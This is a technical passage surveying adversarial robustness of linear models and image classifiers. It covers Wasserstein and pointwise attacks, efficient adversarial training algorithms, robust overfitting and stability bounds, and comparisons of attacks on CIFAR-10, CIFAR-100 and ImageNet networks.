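$W_2$ training with Euclidean distance is easier to analyse. Setting the gradient of $\sqrt{R_2}$ to zero gives the ridge regression equation, with a penalty equal to $\varepsilon$ times the root mean square residual divided by $\|w\|_2$. Unless it fits the data exactly or has zero weights, the trained model is therefore a ridge regression model, and existing ridge regression theory applies to it. Pointwise training has an extra term that depends on the signs of the residuals, and in finite samples it generally produces a different model.

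### Gaussian classes without a trade-off

The trade-off can vanish in classification. Mehrabi and colleagues consider two Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, linear classifiers and the zero-one loss. With Euclidean distance and identity covariance, the classifier $w=\mu$ minimises both the standard error and the $W_2$ robust error.

The same classifier is optimal under a pointwise attack. The effect of either attack depends only on how far the inputs lie from the decision boundary. This distance, counted as negative for misclassified inputs, is Gaussian with mean $\mu^\top w/\|w\|_2$ and variance 1. Choosing $w=\mu$ maximizes the mean without changing the variance, so no other direction does better against either attacker at any radius.

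An $\ell_\infty$ ground norm breaks this, because the distance is then $y\,w^\top x/\|w\|_1$ and its spread depends on $w$. Suppose $\mu=(2,\,0.5)$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, and compare $w=\mu$ with a classifier that uses only the first feature:

| Classifier | Standard error | Pointwise robust error | $W_2$ robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features, $w=\mu$ | 2.0% | 7.3% | 32% |
| First feature only | 2.3% | 6.7% | 28% |

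Dropping the weak feature helps against both attackers, and keeping it does more harm against the distributional attacker. Mehrabi and colleagues also find a trade-off for the $\ell_\infty$ norm. They trace the trade-off curve by minimising weighted sums of the two errors, which could miss parts of the curve because the zero-one error isn't convex in the model's weights.

### Solving the training problem

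Adversarial training of a linear model with squared or logistic loss is a convex problem once the inner problem is solved in closed form. Solving it can still be slow because the norm is not differentiable everywhere, and the error of subgradient descent on the pointwise logistic loss shrinks only as $1/\sqrt k$ after $k$ steps.

Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, remove the kinks from the objective by adding one variable:

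$$\min_{w,\,t}\;\frac1n\sum_i h(m_i-t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad t\ge\varepsilon\|w\|_*$$

Since $h$ decreases, the best $t$ is the smallest allowed, which recovers the original problem. The objective is now smooth, and a projection that takes little computation enforces the constraint. Projected gradient descent converges at a rate of $1/k$, and an accelerated version at $1/k^2$. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of $10^{-4}$ takes 100 accelerated steps instead of $10^8$ subgradient steps.

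For regression they use the identity

$$(a+b)^2=\min_{0<\eta<1}\Big\{\frac{a^2}{\eta}+\frac{b^2}{1-\eta}\Big\}$$

for positive $a$ and $b$. It turns each term $(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*)^2$ into a weighted sum of squares, so the algorithm can alternate between updating the weights of that sum and solving a ridge regression. On the genomes of 504 lines of wheat this took under five minutes, while a general-purpose convex solver had not finished after a day.

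Their default radius comes from the zero-weight threshold, $\|X^\top y\|_\infty/\|y\|_1$. They compute this threshold for simulated targets that are pure noise and take the 95th percentile, so a model trained on pure noise at this radius has zero weights 95% of the time. For 442 examples and ten independent standardised features, the radius is about 0.17.

On the wheat data, this default explained 35% of the variance, compared with 38% for a Lasso tuned by cross-validation. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 0.2, the adversarially trained models did better than the Lasso on all seven regression datasets. The margin was small on diamond prices, with an $R^2$ of 0.64 against the Lasso's 0.61, and large on the abalone data, with 0.18 against $-0.37$.

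Distributional training of these models is also convex. Selvi and colleagues write logistic regression under their combined attack as a convex program that standard solvers can solve in polynomial time, even when the attacker may flip labels with a penalty. They then weaken the attacker by requiring the shifted distribution to lie in a second Wasserstein ball, centred on auxiliary data. This makes the exact problem NP-hard, even with one example in each dataset, so they solve a convex approximation instead.

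## Robust overfitting and the stability of training

Networks often reach their best robust test accuracy well before adversarial training ends. After that, robust error keeps falling on the training images but rises on the test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, called this robust overfitting. Deep networks rarely have this problem in ordinary training, so practitioners usually train them for as long as they can.

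### The first measurements

Rice and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks and cut the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs (passes over the data). Robust test error fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training. They found the same pattern on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet.

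| Dataset | Attack | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |
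| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 76/255 | 63.0% | 94.8% |

The $\ell_2$ attack caused less overfitting on the three sets of small images, but its radius of about 0.5 is also much smaller than the Euclidean distance of 1.74 that the $\ell_\infty$ attack allows.

The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is to stop training early. With the stopping point chosen on 1,000 held-out images, a smaller network, ResNet-18, had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint in hindsight. Early stopping also lowered the robust error of plain PGD training to 42.3%, in the same evaluation where the reported error for TRADES was 43.4%, so the apparent advantage of TRADES came largely from stopping early.

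When training ran to the end, none of the other remedies did better than early stopping. The final error was 55.2% with an $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights, 53.0% with an $\ell_1$ penalty, 49.1% with mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels) and 48.8% with cutout (which masks part of each image). Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier gave 47.1% on average, with large swings between epochs. Combined with early stopping, the extra images lowered the error to 40.2%, the only clear improvement over early stopping alone. Wider networks had lower errors throughout, but their error still rose after the best checkpoint.

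Later work reduced robust overfitting but did not eliminate it. In 2022, Xiao and colleagues wrote that weight averaging and early stopping had some success but that the remaining generalization gap was still large. Plain PGD training overfits about as much as it did in 2020. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 52.9% and fell to 45.2% by the end of training.

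### Replacing one training example

Algorithmic stability offers one explanation. If replacing one of the $n$ training examples and retraining with the same random choices hardly changes the final weights, the model can't depend much on any single example, and its loss on examples it has seen should be close to its loss on new ones. More exactly, the expected generalization gap is at most the largest expected change in loss that one replacement can cause at any input.

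Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) bounded this change for stochastic gradient descent. Suppose the loss is convex in the weights, its gradient has length at most $L$ and Lipschitz constant $\beta$, and the step size $\alpha$ is at most $1/\beta$. A step draws the replaced example with probability $1/n$, and then the two runs move apart by at most $2\alpha L$. Otherwise both runs use the same example, and the step can't push them apart. With a single weight, for instance, the slope in the run with the larger weight exceeds the slope in the other run by between 0 and $\beta$ times the distance between them, so the step shrinks that distance or leaves it unchanged.

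After $T$ steps the expected distance is therefore at most $2\alpha LT/n$, and the expected generalization gap is at most $2L^2\alpha T/n$, which goes to zero as the training set grows.

The argument for the shared examples fails under a pointwise attack. In the one-weight example with radius 0.6, the slope of the robust loss jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at $\theta=0$. Suppose the two runs are at $-0.0001$ and $0.0001$ and take a step of size 0.1 on the same example. They land at $-0.0201$ and $-0.0799$, so the distance between them grows from 0.0002 to about 0.06.

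Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) dealt with this by applying a general bound for non-smooth convex losses, which adds a term of order $L\alpha\sqrt T$ to the distance. As Xiao and colleagues object, this term doesn't contain the attack radius, so it is as large for a negligible attack as for a strong one. They start instead from the gradient bound of Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, in which the gradients at two nearly equal settings of the weights can still differ by $\eta=2\varepsilon L_{\theta z}$. Each shared step can then add $\alpha\eta$ to the distance, which gives

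$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;\frac{2L^2\alpha T}{n}+L\eta\,\alpha T$$

The second term grows with the attack radius and the length of training, and more data does not reduce it. With $L=L_{\theta z}=1$, a radius of 0.03 and 50,000 examples, it is 1,500 times as large as the first term.

Xiao and colleagues find a similar term for non-convex losses with decreasing step sizes. If the robust loss is strongly convex, the term stops growing with $T$ but still does not shrink with $n$.

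To explain robust overfitting, they add the usual bound on the optimization error, $D^2/(\alpha T)+L^2\alpha$, where $D$ is the starting distance from the best weights. The total first falls as the optimization error shrinks, then rises. With the values above, $D=10$ and $\alpha=0.01$, it is lowest after about 4,100 steps, compared with about 158,000 without an attack.

### How much the stability bound explains

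For convex losses, the growth in proportion to $T$ is an artefact of the proof. A lemma that Xiao and colleagues prove on the way leads to a sharper bound, which they do not state. Let $\delta_t$ be the distance between the runs before a shared step and $g$ the length of the difference between their gradients. Then

$$\delta_{t+1}^2\;\le\;\delta_t^2+\alpha^2\big(g^2-2\max(0,\,g-\eta)^2\big)\;\le\;\delta_t^2+2\alpha^2\eta^2$$

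Except when they train on the replaced example, two runs on a convex loss separate only by overshooting, as they did when they swapped sides in the earlier illustration. The squares of these overshoots add up, so the distance they cause grows at most like $\sqrt T$. With the effect of the replaced example added, the expected distance between the runs is at most $\sqrt2\,\alpha\eta\sqrt T+2\alpha LT/n$.

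With the same values and 80,000 steps, this lowers the attack term in the generalization bound from 48 to 0.24 and moves the best stopping time from 4,100 steps to about 71,000. The total still falls and then rises, but the stopping time depends too heavily on the proof to be a prediction about real training.

Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $\alpha\eta\sqrt T$ on the distance, which matches the sharper upper bound. They use an artificial loss with at least as many weights as training steps, where each step overshoots along a new coordinate. This shows that no better bound follows from these assumptions alone, but not that adversarial training of a real network is unstable or that distant weights lead to a large generalization gap.

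The timing of robust overfitting is harder to reconcile with the theory. Each step adds to the bound in proportion to the step size, so the bound should grow more slowly once the learning rate falls. But in Rice and colleagues' experiments, robust test error started to climb shortly after the first learning rate cut. Xiao and colleagues also saw robust overfitting with a constant learning rate, so the cut isn't necessary for it to occur. In their experiments, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger attack radii, as the bound suggests.

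The bound also can't explain why models overfit more on one dataset than on another when the constants are the same. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that uniform stability, the measure used here, is the same for every data distribution.

The theory supports two of the practical remedies. Early stopping reduces $T$. Averaging the weights over the whole run halves the generalization bound without changing the bound on the optimization error. The generalization bound falls because late gradients affect only a few of the averaged weights.

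### What a penalty on distance changes

The penalised attack avoids the extra term when $\gamma>L_{zz}$, because the robust surrogate $\phi_\gamma$ is then smooth in the weights. If the loss is also convex in the weights and the step size is at most $1/L_\phi$, the argument of Hardt and colleagues applies unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma]-\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\phi_\gamma]\big]\;\le\;\frac{2L^2\alpha T}{n}$$

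This is an inference from published results. Xiao and colleagues derive a $1/n$ bound for a loss that is itself strongly concave in the input, and they credit Farnia and Ozdaglar (2021) with a bound of the same order for min-max problems whose inner problem is strongly concave. Xiao and colleagues do not analyze $\phi_\gamma$, but the missing step is short because the penalty provides the concavity and does not depend on the weights.

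The right side of the bound doesn't contain $\gamma$, so lowering the penalty towards $L_{zz}$ doesn't change the bound for a given $\alpha T$. However, it reduces the permitted step size, so training takes more computation. In the logistic regression example, lowering $\gamma$ from 3 to 1.01 reduces the largest permitted step size from 0.73 to 0.0044, so the same $\alpha T$ takes 164 times as many steps. The same change raises the limit on the attacker's movement from 0.67 to 1.98.

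Below the threshold, the best attack can jump, which brings back a term that does not shrink with $n$. If the input gradient has length at most $G$ and the cost is half the squared distance, the attacker moves at most $G/\gamma$. The gradient of $\phi_\gamma$ can then jump by at most $2L_{\theta z}G/\gamma$, which is the same bound as for a fixed ball of radius $G/\gamma$.

Stability is guaranteed only with the same large penalty that the convergence proof for WRM requires. For large networks, this penalty restricts the attacker to very small perturbations. The guarantee also applies to the penalised loss, so it doesn't bound the generalization gap under a fixed-radius attack.

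Replacing the fixed ball with a distributional attack does not by itself prevent robust overfitting. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested a method by Bui and colleagues (2022) that learns the penalty during training, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from a peak of 53.2% to 46.6% at the end. That method's distance cost is piecewise linear and adds no curvature to the inner problem, so the experiment doesn't test the inference about $\phi_\gamma$.

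### Smoothing over the weights

The kinks can also be removed without weakening the attacker. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) notes that if the ordinary loss is smooth, the robust loss is weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough quadratic in the weights makes it convex. Taking a maximum can only create kinks that bend upwards, which do not break convexity.

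Zhang, Wang and Arora (2024), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*, use a related property of wide two-layer networks with smooth units. They replace the robust training loss $\hat L_{\mathrm{rob}}$ by its Moreau envelope

$$M_\mu(W)=\min_U\Big\{\hat L_{\mathrm{rob}}(U)+\frac1{2\mu}\|U-W\|^2\Big\}$$

For small enough $\mu$, the minimising weights $U^*$ are unique and change smoothly with $W$. The gradient of the envelope is $(W-U^*)/\mu$. The penalty here applies to movement of the weights, so it does not weaken the attacker inside $\hat L_{\mathrm{rob}}$.

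When training uses the envelope with exact minimisation, the distance between runs on neighbouring datasets is of order $\alpha T/n$. Ordinary adversarial training of the same networks adds a term of order $\alpha\sqrt T$, plus $\sqrt{\beta_1\alpha T}$ if each attack falls short of the maximum loss by up to $\beta_1$. The envelope's disadvantage is that every update requires solving a min-max problem for $U^*$.

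For ordinary adversarial training, Zhang, Wang and Arora also bound the robust test loss, for any data distribution and any set of perturbations. At the best training step, the network's expected robust loss is at most 1.1 times that of any reference network, plus a term of order $1/\sqrt T$ that grows with the squared distance between the starting weights and the reference weights. If a nearly perfect robust network lies near the start, training on $n$ examples for about $n^2$ steps brings the loss down to order $1/n$. This requires attacks accurate to about $1/n$ and a network width of order $n^2$. For 50,000 examples, that width is 2.5 billion units if the constant is 1.

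### Guarding against the attack and sampling error together

Another approach builds sampling error into the training problem. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023) split the error behind robust overfitting into statistical error, which comes from having only a sample of the data, and adversarial error, which comes from the attack. Increasing the pointwise radius is a poor way to account for the statistical error. Selvi and colleagues note that a $W_\infty$ ball leaves the labels fixed and usually needs a very large radius to give a useful guarantee for new data.

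Their combined attack on logistic regression uses the $W_1$ ball to cover sampling error. A ball large enough to contain the true distribution may also contain many implausible ones. A second ball, centred on auxiliary data such as synthetic records or data from another region, excludes some of these.

Suppose, for example, that the training data have mean 0 and the first ball has radius 1. The means of two distributions can't differ by more than their $W_1$ distance, so the attacker can choose any mean from $-1$ to 1. If the auxiliary data have mean 1.5 and the true distribution is known to lie within 0.7 of them, the mean must be between 0.8 and 1. The second radius has to be chosen, however, and if it is too small, the intersection may exclude the true distribution, and the guarantee then fails. Selvi and colleagues report that the method outperforms benchmark approaches on standard datasets.

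Bennouna and colleagues' holistic robust training for neural networks combines protection against corrupted data with a limit on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ in the probabilities they assign. When no training data are corrupted, the method amounts to adversarial training with extra weight on the examples with the highest loss.

Liu, Wang and colleagues put the KL limit on top of a Wasserstein attack. Their attacker first moves the training distribution $P_n$ to some $Q$ with $W_p(P_n,Q)\le\varepsilon$, then replaces $Q$ by any $P'$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P')\le r$. They prove that the worst loss over all such $P'$, computed with the slightly larger transport radius $\varepsilon+\sigma$, bounds the robust test loss under a pointwise attack of radius $\varepsilon$. This holds for all weights at once with probability at least

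$$1-e^{-rn}\Big(\frac4\delta\Big)^{m(\delta)},\qquad \delta=\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\text{diameter}+1}\Big)^p$$

where the diameter is that of the data space and $m(\delta)$ is the number of balls of radius $\delta$ needed to cover it. The loss need not be Lipschitz, and the number of weights doesn't matter.

The value of $m(\delta)$ can be too large for the condition to be practical, although Liu, Wang and colleagues argue otherwise because images have low intrinsic dimension, about 26 for CIFAR-10. If the images filled a 26-dimensional cube with side 1, covering it at $p=1$ and $\sigma=8/255$ would take about $10^{39}$ balls. With 50,000 examples, $r$ would then have to be about $10^{35}$ for the probability to be positive, whereas the experiments use $r=0.1$.

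The training algorithm also solves an easier problem than the theorem requires. With $r=0.1$, the attacker in the theorem may place up to $1-e^{-0.1}$, or 9.5%, of the probability anywhere in the data space. This freedom lets the set contain the true distribution, which puts probability where there are no training examples. The algorithm, however, only reweights the attacked examples in each batch. For two examples with losses 1 and 3, it raises the weight of the second from 50% to 71% and the average loss from 2 to 2.43. The reweighted loss is lower than the one in the theorem, so even a small value would not certify the test loss.

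The experiments still show less robust overfitting. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 10-step PGD attack with $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255.

| Network and training | Best | Final | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | 52.9% | 45.2% | 7.8 |
| ResNet-18, holistic | 51.2% | 47.3% | 3.9 |
| ResNet-18, Wasserstein and KL | 52.0% | 48.6% | 3.4 |
| Wide network, PGD | 55.6% | 48.8% | 6.8 |
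| Wide network, holistic | 52.5% | 48.5% | 4.0 |
| Wide network, Wasserstein and KL | 53.9% | 51.3% | 2.6 |

The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-100, where the drop was 5.9 points for the Wasserstein and KL method and 7.5 for PGD. A larger $r$ reduced overfitting further but lowered clean accuracy from 84.8% at $r=0$ to 80.4% at $r=0.2$.

Both combined methods lose less accuracy by the end of training partly because they peak lower. On both CIFAR-10 networks, the best checkpoint from plain PGD training beats the best from either method. These checkpoints were chosen on test data, but Rice and colleagues lost only 0.2 points by choosing on held-out images instead. Early stopping with plain PGD still looks like the better choice for a user who can hold out 1,000 images.

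### Overfitted networks that remain robust

A network that completely fits the attacked training data can still have good robust test accuracy. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, construct infinitely many ReLU networks with arbitrarily small robust training error and a robust test error of the same order as the lowest possible. They assume that the classes are well separated, the data are of fairly high quality, and the attack radius is small. If the function to be learned is smooth enough, the number of weights need only be proportional to the number of examples.

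This can happen, for example, if we take an accurate, robust classifier and change its answer only inside the attack balls around mislabelled training points. The new classifier fits every attacked training point, including the mislabelled ones. With 100 mislabelled points in the unit square, uniformly distributed inputs and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.01, the changes affect at most 4% of inputs.

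However, an attacker can push any input within 0.02 of a mislabelled point into one of those regions, which raises the affected share to as much as 16%. Shi and colleagues likewise prove that the robust test error of their networks remains higher than the ordinary test error.

They cite a separation of 0.212 between classes in CIFAR-10, well above the usual attack radius of 0.031, so the separation assumption is plausible there. But their theorem proves only that good overfitted networks exist, not that gradient descent finds them, and the networks that PGD training finds on CIFAR-10 are evidently worse. The benign overfitting theorem for two-layer networks does cover training, but it requires stronger assumptions about the data. For regression, Shi and colleagues prove that overfitted networks can learn at almost the best possible rate, but their result covers only error on clean data.

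## Neural networks measured under both kinds of attack

The attacker's best response has a formula in a linear model, but an algorithm has to search for it in a deep network. The search is harder for a distributional attack because the attacker also has to divide one budget among thousands of test images. An attack that divides the budget badly makes a network look more robust than it is.

### A gradient step that varies between images

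Bai and colleagues built their 2023 attack on the first-order formula for the damage. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss at input $i$. To first order, the best $W_2$ attack of radius $\varepsilon$ moves each of $n$ inputs in its steepest direction by the distance

$$t_i=\varepsilon\,\frac{\|g_i\|_*}{\sqrt{\tfrac1n\sum_j\|g_j\|_*^2}}$$

The mean of $t_i^2$ is then $\varepsilon^2$. In the earlier example with inputs 1 and 7, this rule gives the optimal movements, 0.2 and 1.4. For other values of $p$, the distance each input moves is proportional to $\|g_i\|_*^{q-1}$, where $\tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$. At $p=\infty$ the exponent is zero, so every input moves by $\varepsilon$ and the attack is FGSM.

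The full attack takes 50 smaller steps. When the root mean square movement exceeds $\varepsilon$, the attack shrinks all the movements by the same factor. Computing the exact $W_2$ distance would require finding the best matching between altered and original images. To save computation, Bai and colleagues pair each altered image with its own original. This pairing may overstate the distance but never understates it, so the attack stays within its budget.

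The attack's success depends heavily on the loss that guides it. Cross-entropy tends to have its largest gradients on images that the network already misclassifies, so an attacker who follows it uses much of the budget on images where no further gain is possible. Bai and colleagues use a loss that is zero on misclassified images. On correctly classified images, it is the negative of the gap between the two highest class scores, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores.

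The tested networks came from RobustBench, a public collection of models with published robustness scores, and were evaluated on CIFAR-10. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, their average accuracy was 57.7% under pointwise AutoAttack. Under the $W_2$ attack, it was 45.5% with the new loss and 61.3% with cross-entropy. The true $W_2$ accuracy can't exceed the pointwise 57.7%, so the cross-entropy version failed to find the most damaging perturbations. At a Euclidean radius of 0.5, the average was 75.8% under AutoAttack and 61.7% under the $W_2$ attack.

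### Finding errors first, then spending the budget

The gradient attack still wastes perturbation budget on images that it changes without causing an error, and on images that it pushes well past the decision boundary. Le and colleagues avoid both problems by separating the search for errors from the allocation of the budget.

For each correctly classified CIFAR-10 image, their search tries the three wrong labels with the highest scores. For each label, it takes up to 16 steps of length $\varepsilon/4$, each in the direction that most raises the wrong label's score relative to the right one. Once the image is misclassified, eight rounds of bisection between the last correct point and the first misclassified one locate the boundary on that segment to within about $\varepsilon/1000$. The search keeps the closest misclassified point it finds across the three labels.

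A linear program then uses the distances from the search to solve the knapsack problem described earlier. The resulting accuracy is an upper bound on the true $W_2$ accuracy.

A CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 kept 46.7% accuracy under the gradient attack of Bai and colleagues. Le and colleagues lowered this to 31.4% by taking the images that attack produced at radii $\varepsilon$ and $4\varepsilon$, refining them by bisection and reallocating the mass. Their own search lowered it to 25.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the budget better. Bisection alone lowered average accuracy under finite-$p$ attacks by 3 to 20 points, depending on the dataset and the attack that supplied the candidates.

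A pointwise attack has no shared budget to allocate. In this setting, AutoAttack found more errors than the new search, leaving the same network with 55.5% accuracy rather than 58.5%.

The two-stage attack may look stronger than it is. Le and colleagues let inputs be any vectors, and the search, as published, doesn't clip pixel values to their valid range, so some of the misclassified inputs it finds may not be valid images.

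### Accuracies at equal radius

Le and colleagues tested 18 RobustBench networks with $\ell_\infty$ distance, at a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 networks included large ones by Bartoldson and co-authors (2024) and Zekai Wang and co-authors (2023), and a smaller one by Yuancheng Xu and co-authors (2023). The $W_\infty$ column gives the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks.

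| Network | Clean | $W_\infty$ | $W_2$, gradient attack | $W_2$, two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson's WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.8% | 58.7% | 42.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Wang's WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.8% | 55.6% | 38.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Wang's WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4% | 67.5% | 52.3% | 34.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Xu's WideResNet-28-10 | 93.7% | 65.8% | 52.4% | 40.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.6% | 55.5% | 46.7% | 25.2% |
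| CIFAR-100, average of four | 71.8% | 37.2% | 23.2% | 9.1% |
| ImageNet, average of four | 69.0% | 45.1% | 35.1% | 17.7% |

Bartoldson's network was the most robust of the ten CIFAR-10 networks under pointwise attack. For comparison, Mądry and colleagues' wide network had 45.8% accuracy under PGD in 2017. A WideResNet trained in the ordinary way had zero accuracy under both kinds of attack.

On Bartoldson's network, the $W_2$ attacker changed the classification of 51% of the images from correct to incorrect. If it used its whole budget on those images, it moved them by a root mean square distance of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{0.51}$, or about 11/255, which exceeds the pointwise limit.

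At equal radius, the distributional attacker is far stronger on real networks, but a smaller radius can cancel the advantage. On one CIFAR-10 network in Bai and colleagues' tests, accuracy was 51.2% under a $W_2$ attack of radius 4/255 and 51.6% under a pointwise attack of radius 8/255. On another network the half-radius $W_2$ attack was clearly weaker, leaving 73.3% accuracy compared with 66.1% under the pointwise attack. These figures come from the gradient attack, so the true $W_2$ accuracies are probably lower.

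The two attacks can also rank networks differently. Xu's network has 5 points less pointwise accuracy than Wang's larger one but 2.5 points more $W_2$ accuracy. This can happen because pointwise accuracy depends only on whether an error lies within $\varepsilon$ of each image, whereas the $W_2$ attacker uses more of its budget the farther it moves an image. If every image lies at distance $1.1\varepsilon$ from an error, the pointwise error is zero and the $W_2$ error is 83%. If a quarter of the images lie at $0.9\varepsilon$ and the rest at $3\varepsilon$, the pointwise error is 25% but the $W_2$ error is only 34%.

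A weak attack can hide differences in robustness. The two WideResNet-28-10 networks look equally robust under the gradient attack, but they differ by 6 points under the two-stage attack.

### When cross-entropy ranks classifiers wrongly

These accuracies count errors, while training minimises a surrogate such as cross-entropy. By Le and colleagues' first theorem, described earlier, cross-entropy can rank classifiers differently from the robust error. In their binary example, a classifier gives the right label a score of $t$ at every input and the other label a score of 0. For any positive $t$ it makes no errors, even under attack, as long as the attack keeps labels fixed. But its cross-entropy, $\log(1+e^{-t})$, is 0.644 at $t=0.1$ and 0.007 at $t=5$. A loss that ranked classifiers by their errors would have the same value at both.

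Their other theorem shows how large the disagreement can be. For every $p$ from 1 to $\infty$ and every positive radius, there are data and two classifiers such that one has no robust error, the other has a robust error as close to 100% as desired, and the second has the lower worst-case cross-entropy.

The binary example can be extended to show this for $W_2$. Put all the data at one point. Classifier A has $t=0.1$ everywhere, so its robust error is zero and its robust cross-entropy is 0.644. Classifier B has $t=5$ everywhere except at a single input, at distance $\varepsilon/\sqrt{0.9}$ from the data, where $t=-0.01$ and the answer is wrong. Moving a share $\nu$ of the mass to that input costs $\nu\varepsilon^2/0.9$, so the attacker can afford to move 90%. B's robust error is therefore 90%, but its robust cross-entropy is only

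$$0.1\cdot0.007+0.9\cdot0.698\approx0.629$$

A pointwise attack produces the same numbers if only 90% of the data lie within reach of B's error.

With more than two classes, cross-entropy and accuracy can disagree even without an attacker. In a ten-class problem, a classifier that always gives the right label slightly more probability than each of the others is always correct, but its cross-entropy is close to $\log 10\approx2.30$. A classifier that splits almost all its probability between the right label and a wrong one, with slightly more on the wrong one, is always wrong, but its cross-entropy is about 0.69.

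Le and colleagues looked for the same effect in trained networks by comparing the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with eight others on the full test set. One of the eight had both higher robust accuracy and higher robust cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 under $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_\infty$ attacks. They also picked individual images on which a network that was wrong had a lower loss than one that correctly classified every attacked version found. These hand-picked images don't show how common the problem is, but the reversal on the full test set wasn't constructed to demonstrate the effect.

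Whether a convergence theorem limits the error depends on how low it brings the loss. By the $\log2$ bound given earlier, a theorem that brings the robust cross-entropy down to 0.07 also brings the error under the same attack down to at most about 10%. Zhang and colleagues' theorem for separated data limits the error in this way. Gao and colleagues' theorem does not limit it if the best loss near initialisation is above 0.69, and the WRM theorem never does.

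The same problem affects a shortcut that Bai and colleagues proposed for estimating robust accuracy. Let $C$ be the average loss on correctly classified images and $W$ the average loss on misclassified ones. If every new error adds $W-C$ to the total loss, an attack that raises the average loss by $r$ can lower accuracy by at most $r/(W-C)$. The shortcut is fast because it gets $r$ from the first-order formula. On a ResNet-18, it took half a second for 100 images, while AutoAttack took almost three minutes.

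But a new error need not add that much to the loss. Suppose $C=0.2$, $W=2.2$ and $r=0.3$, so the estimated drop in accuracy is at most 15 points. An image pushed just over the boundary can have a cross-entropy of 0.7, which adds only 0.5. The same rise in loss would then allow a drop of 60 points. The proof excludes this case by assuming that attacks hardly change the distribution of the misclassified images. At a radius of 8/255, the estimated lower bound was above the measured accuracy for some networks. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the linear approximation, which underestimates the rise in loss at that radius.

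### Training against a $W_2$ attacker

*A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) extends PGD training and TRADES, which both alter each example independently. TRADES minimises the clean loss plus $\beta$ times the difference between the network's predictions on the original and altered images. In the new framework, the attacker chooses a joint distribution of original and altered images, and the loss may depend on both. A $W_\infty$ bound on the attacker recovers the older methods, and other bounds give new ones.

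Bui and colleagues reported that their distributional versions were more robust than the standard ones. In a later comparison, Liu, Wang and colleagues found a gain in peak accuracy of only 0.3 points over plain PGD training.

In 2025, Bai and colleagues trained against the $W_2$ attack. They kept the form of TRADES but replaced its pointwise attacker with their gradient attack at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. They computed the attack from the loss that is flat on misclassified images, but trained the weights with cross-entropy because the flat loss gives no gradient for correcting those errors.

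A $W_2$ budget applies to the whole training set, and recomputing the attack on all of it after each weight update would take too long. Bai and colleagues estimated the root mean square gradient from a random 10% of the data and set each batch's attack radius in proportion to the batch's own root mean square gradient. If the weights stayed fixed, the squared radii of the batches would average $\varepsilon^2$, so the attacks together would stay within the budget.

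They used this to fine-tune five networks that already had good pointwise robustness, for at most 20 epochs on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. The original TRADES network and one by Chen and Lee had been trained only on CIFAR-10. Gowal et al. had trained theirs with additional real images, and Cui et al. and Zekai Wang et al. had each used 20 million synthetic images. The table gives the networks' accuracies under 20-step attacks before and after fine-tuning.

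| Network | Clean | $W_\infty$ | $W_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| Chen and Lee | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| Gowal | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| Cui | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
| Wang | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

All five networks became more robust to the $W_2$ attack and slightly less accurate on clean images. Accuracy under the pointwise attack rose for the two networks trained only on CIFAR-10 and fell for the three trained on additional data.

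The extra data also changed which kind of fine-tuning worked. Retraining only the last layer made the TRADES network worse under both attacks, so Bai and colleagues retrained all of its layers. For the two networks trained with synthetic data, retraining only the last layer gave the best result. When they retrained all layers of Cui's network at the higher of two learning rates, its clean accuracy fell to 64% or lower and its $W_2$ accuracy to about 19%. The short run on a small dataset probably erased some of what the network had learned from 20 million images.

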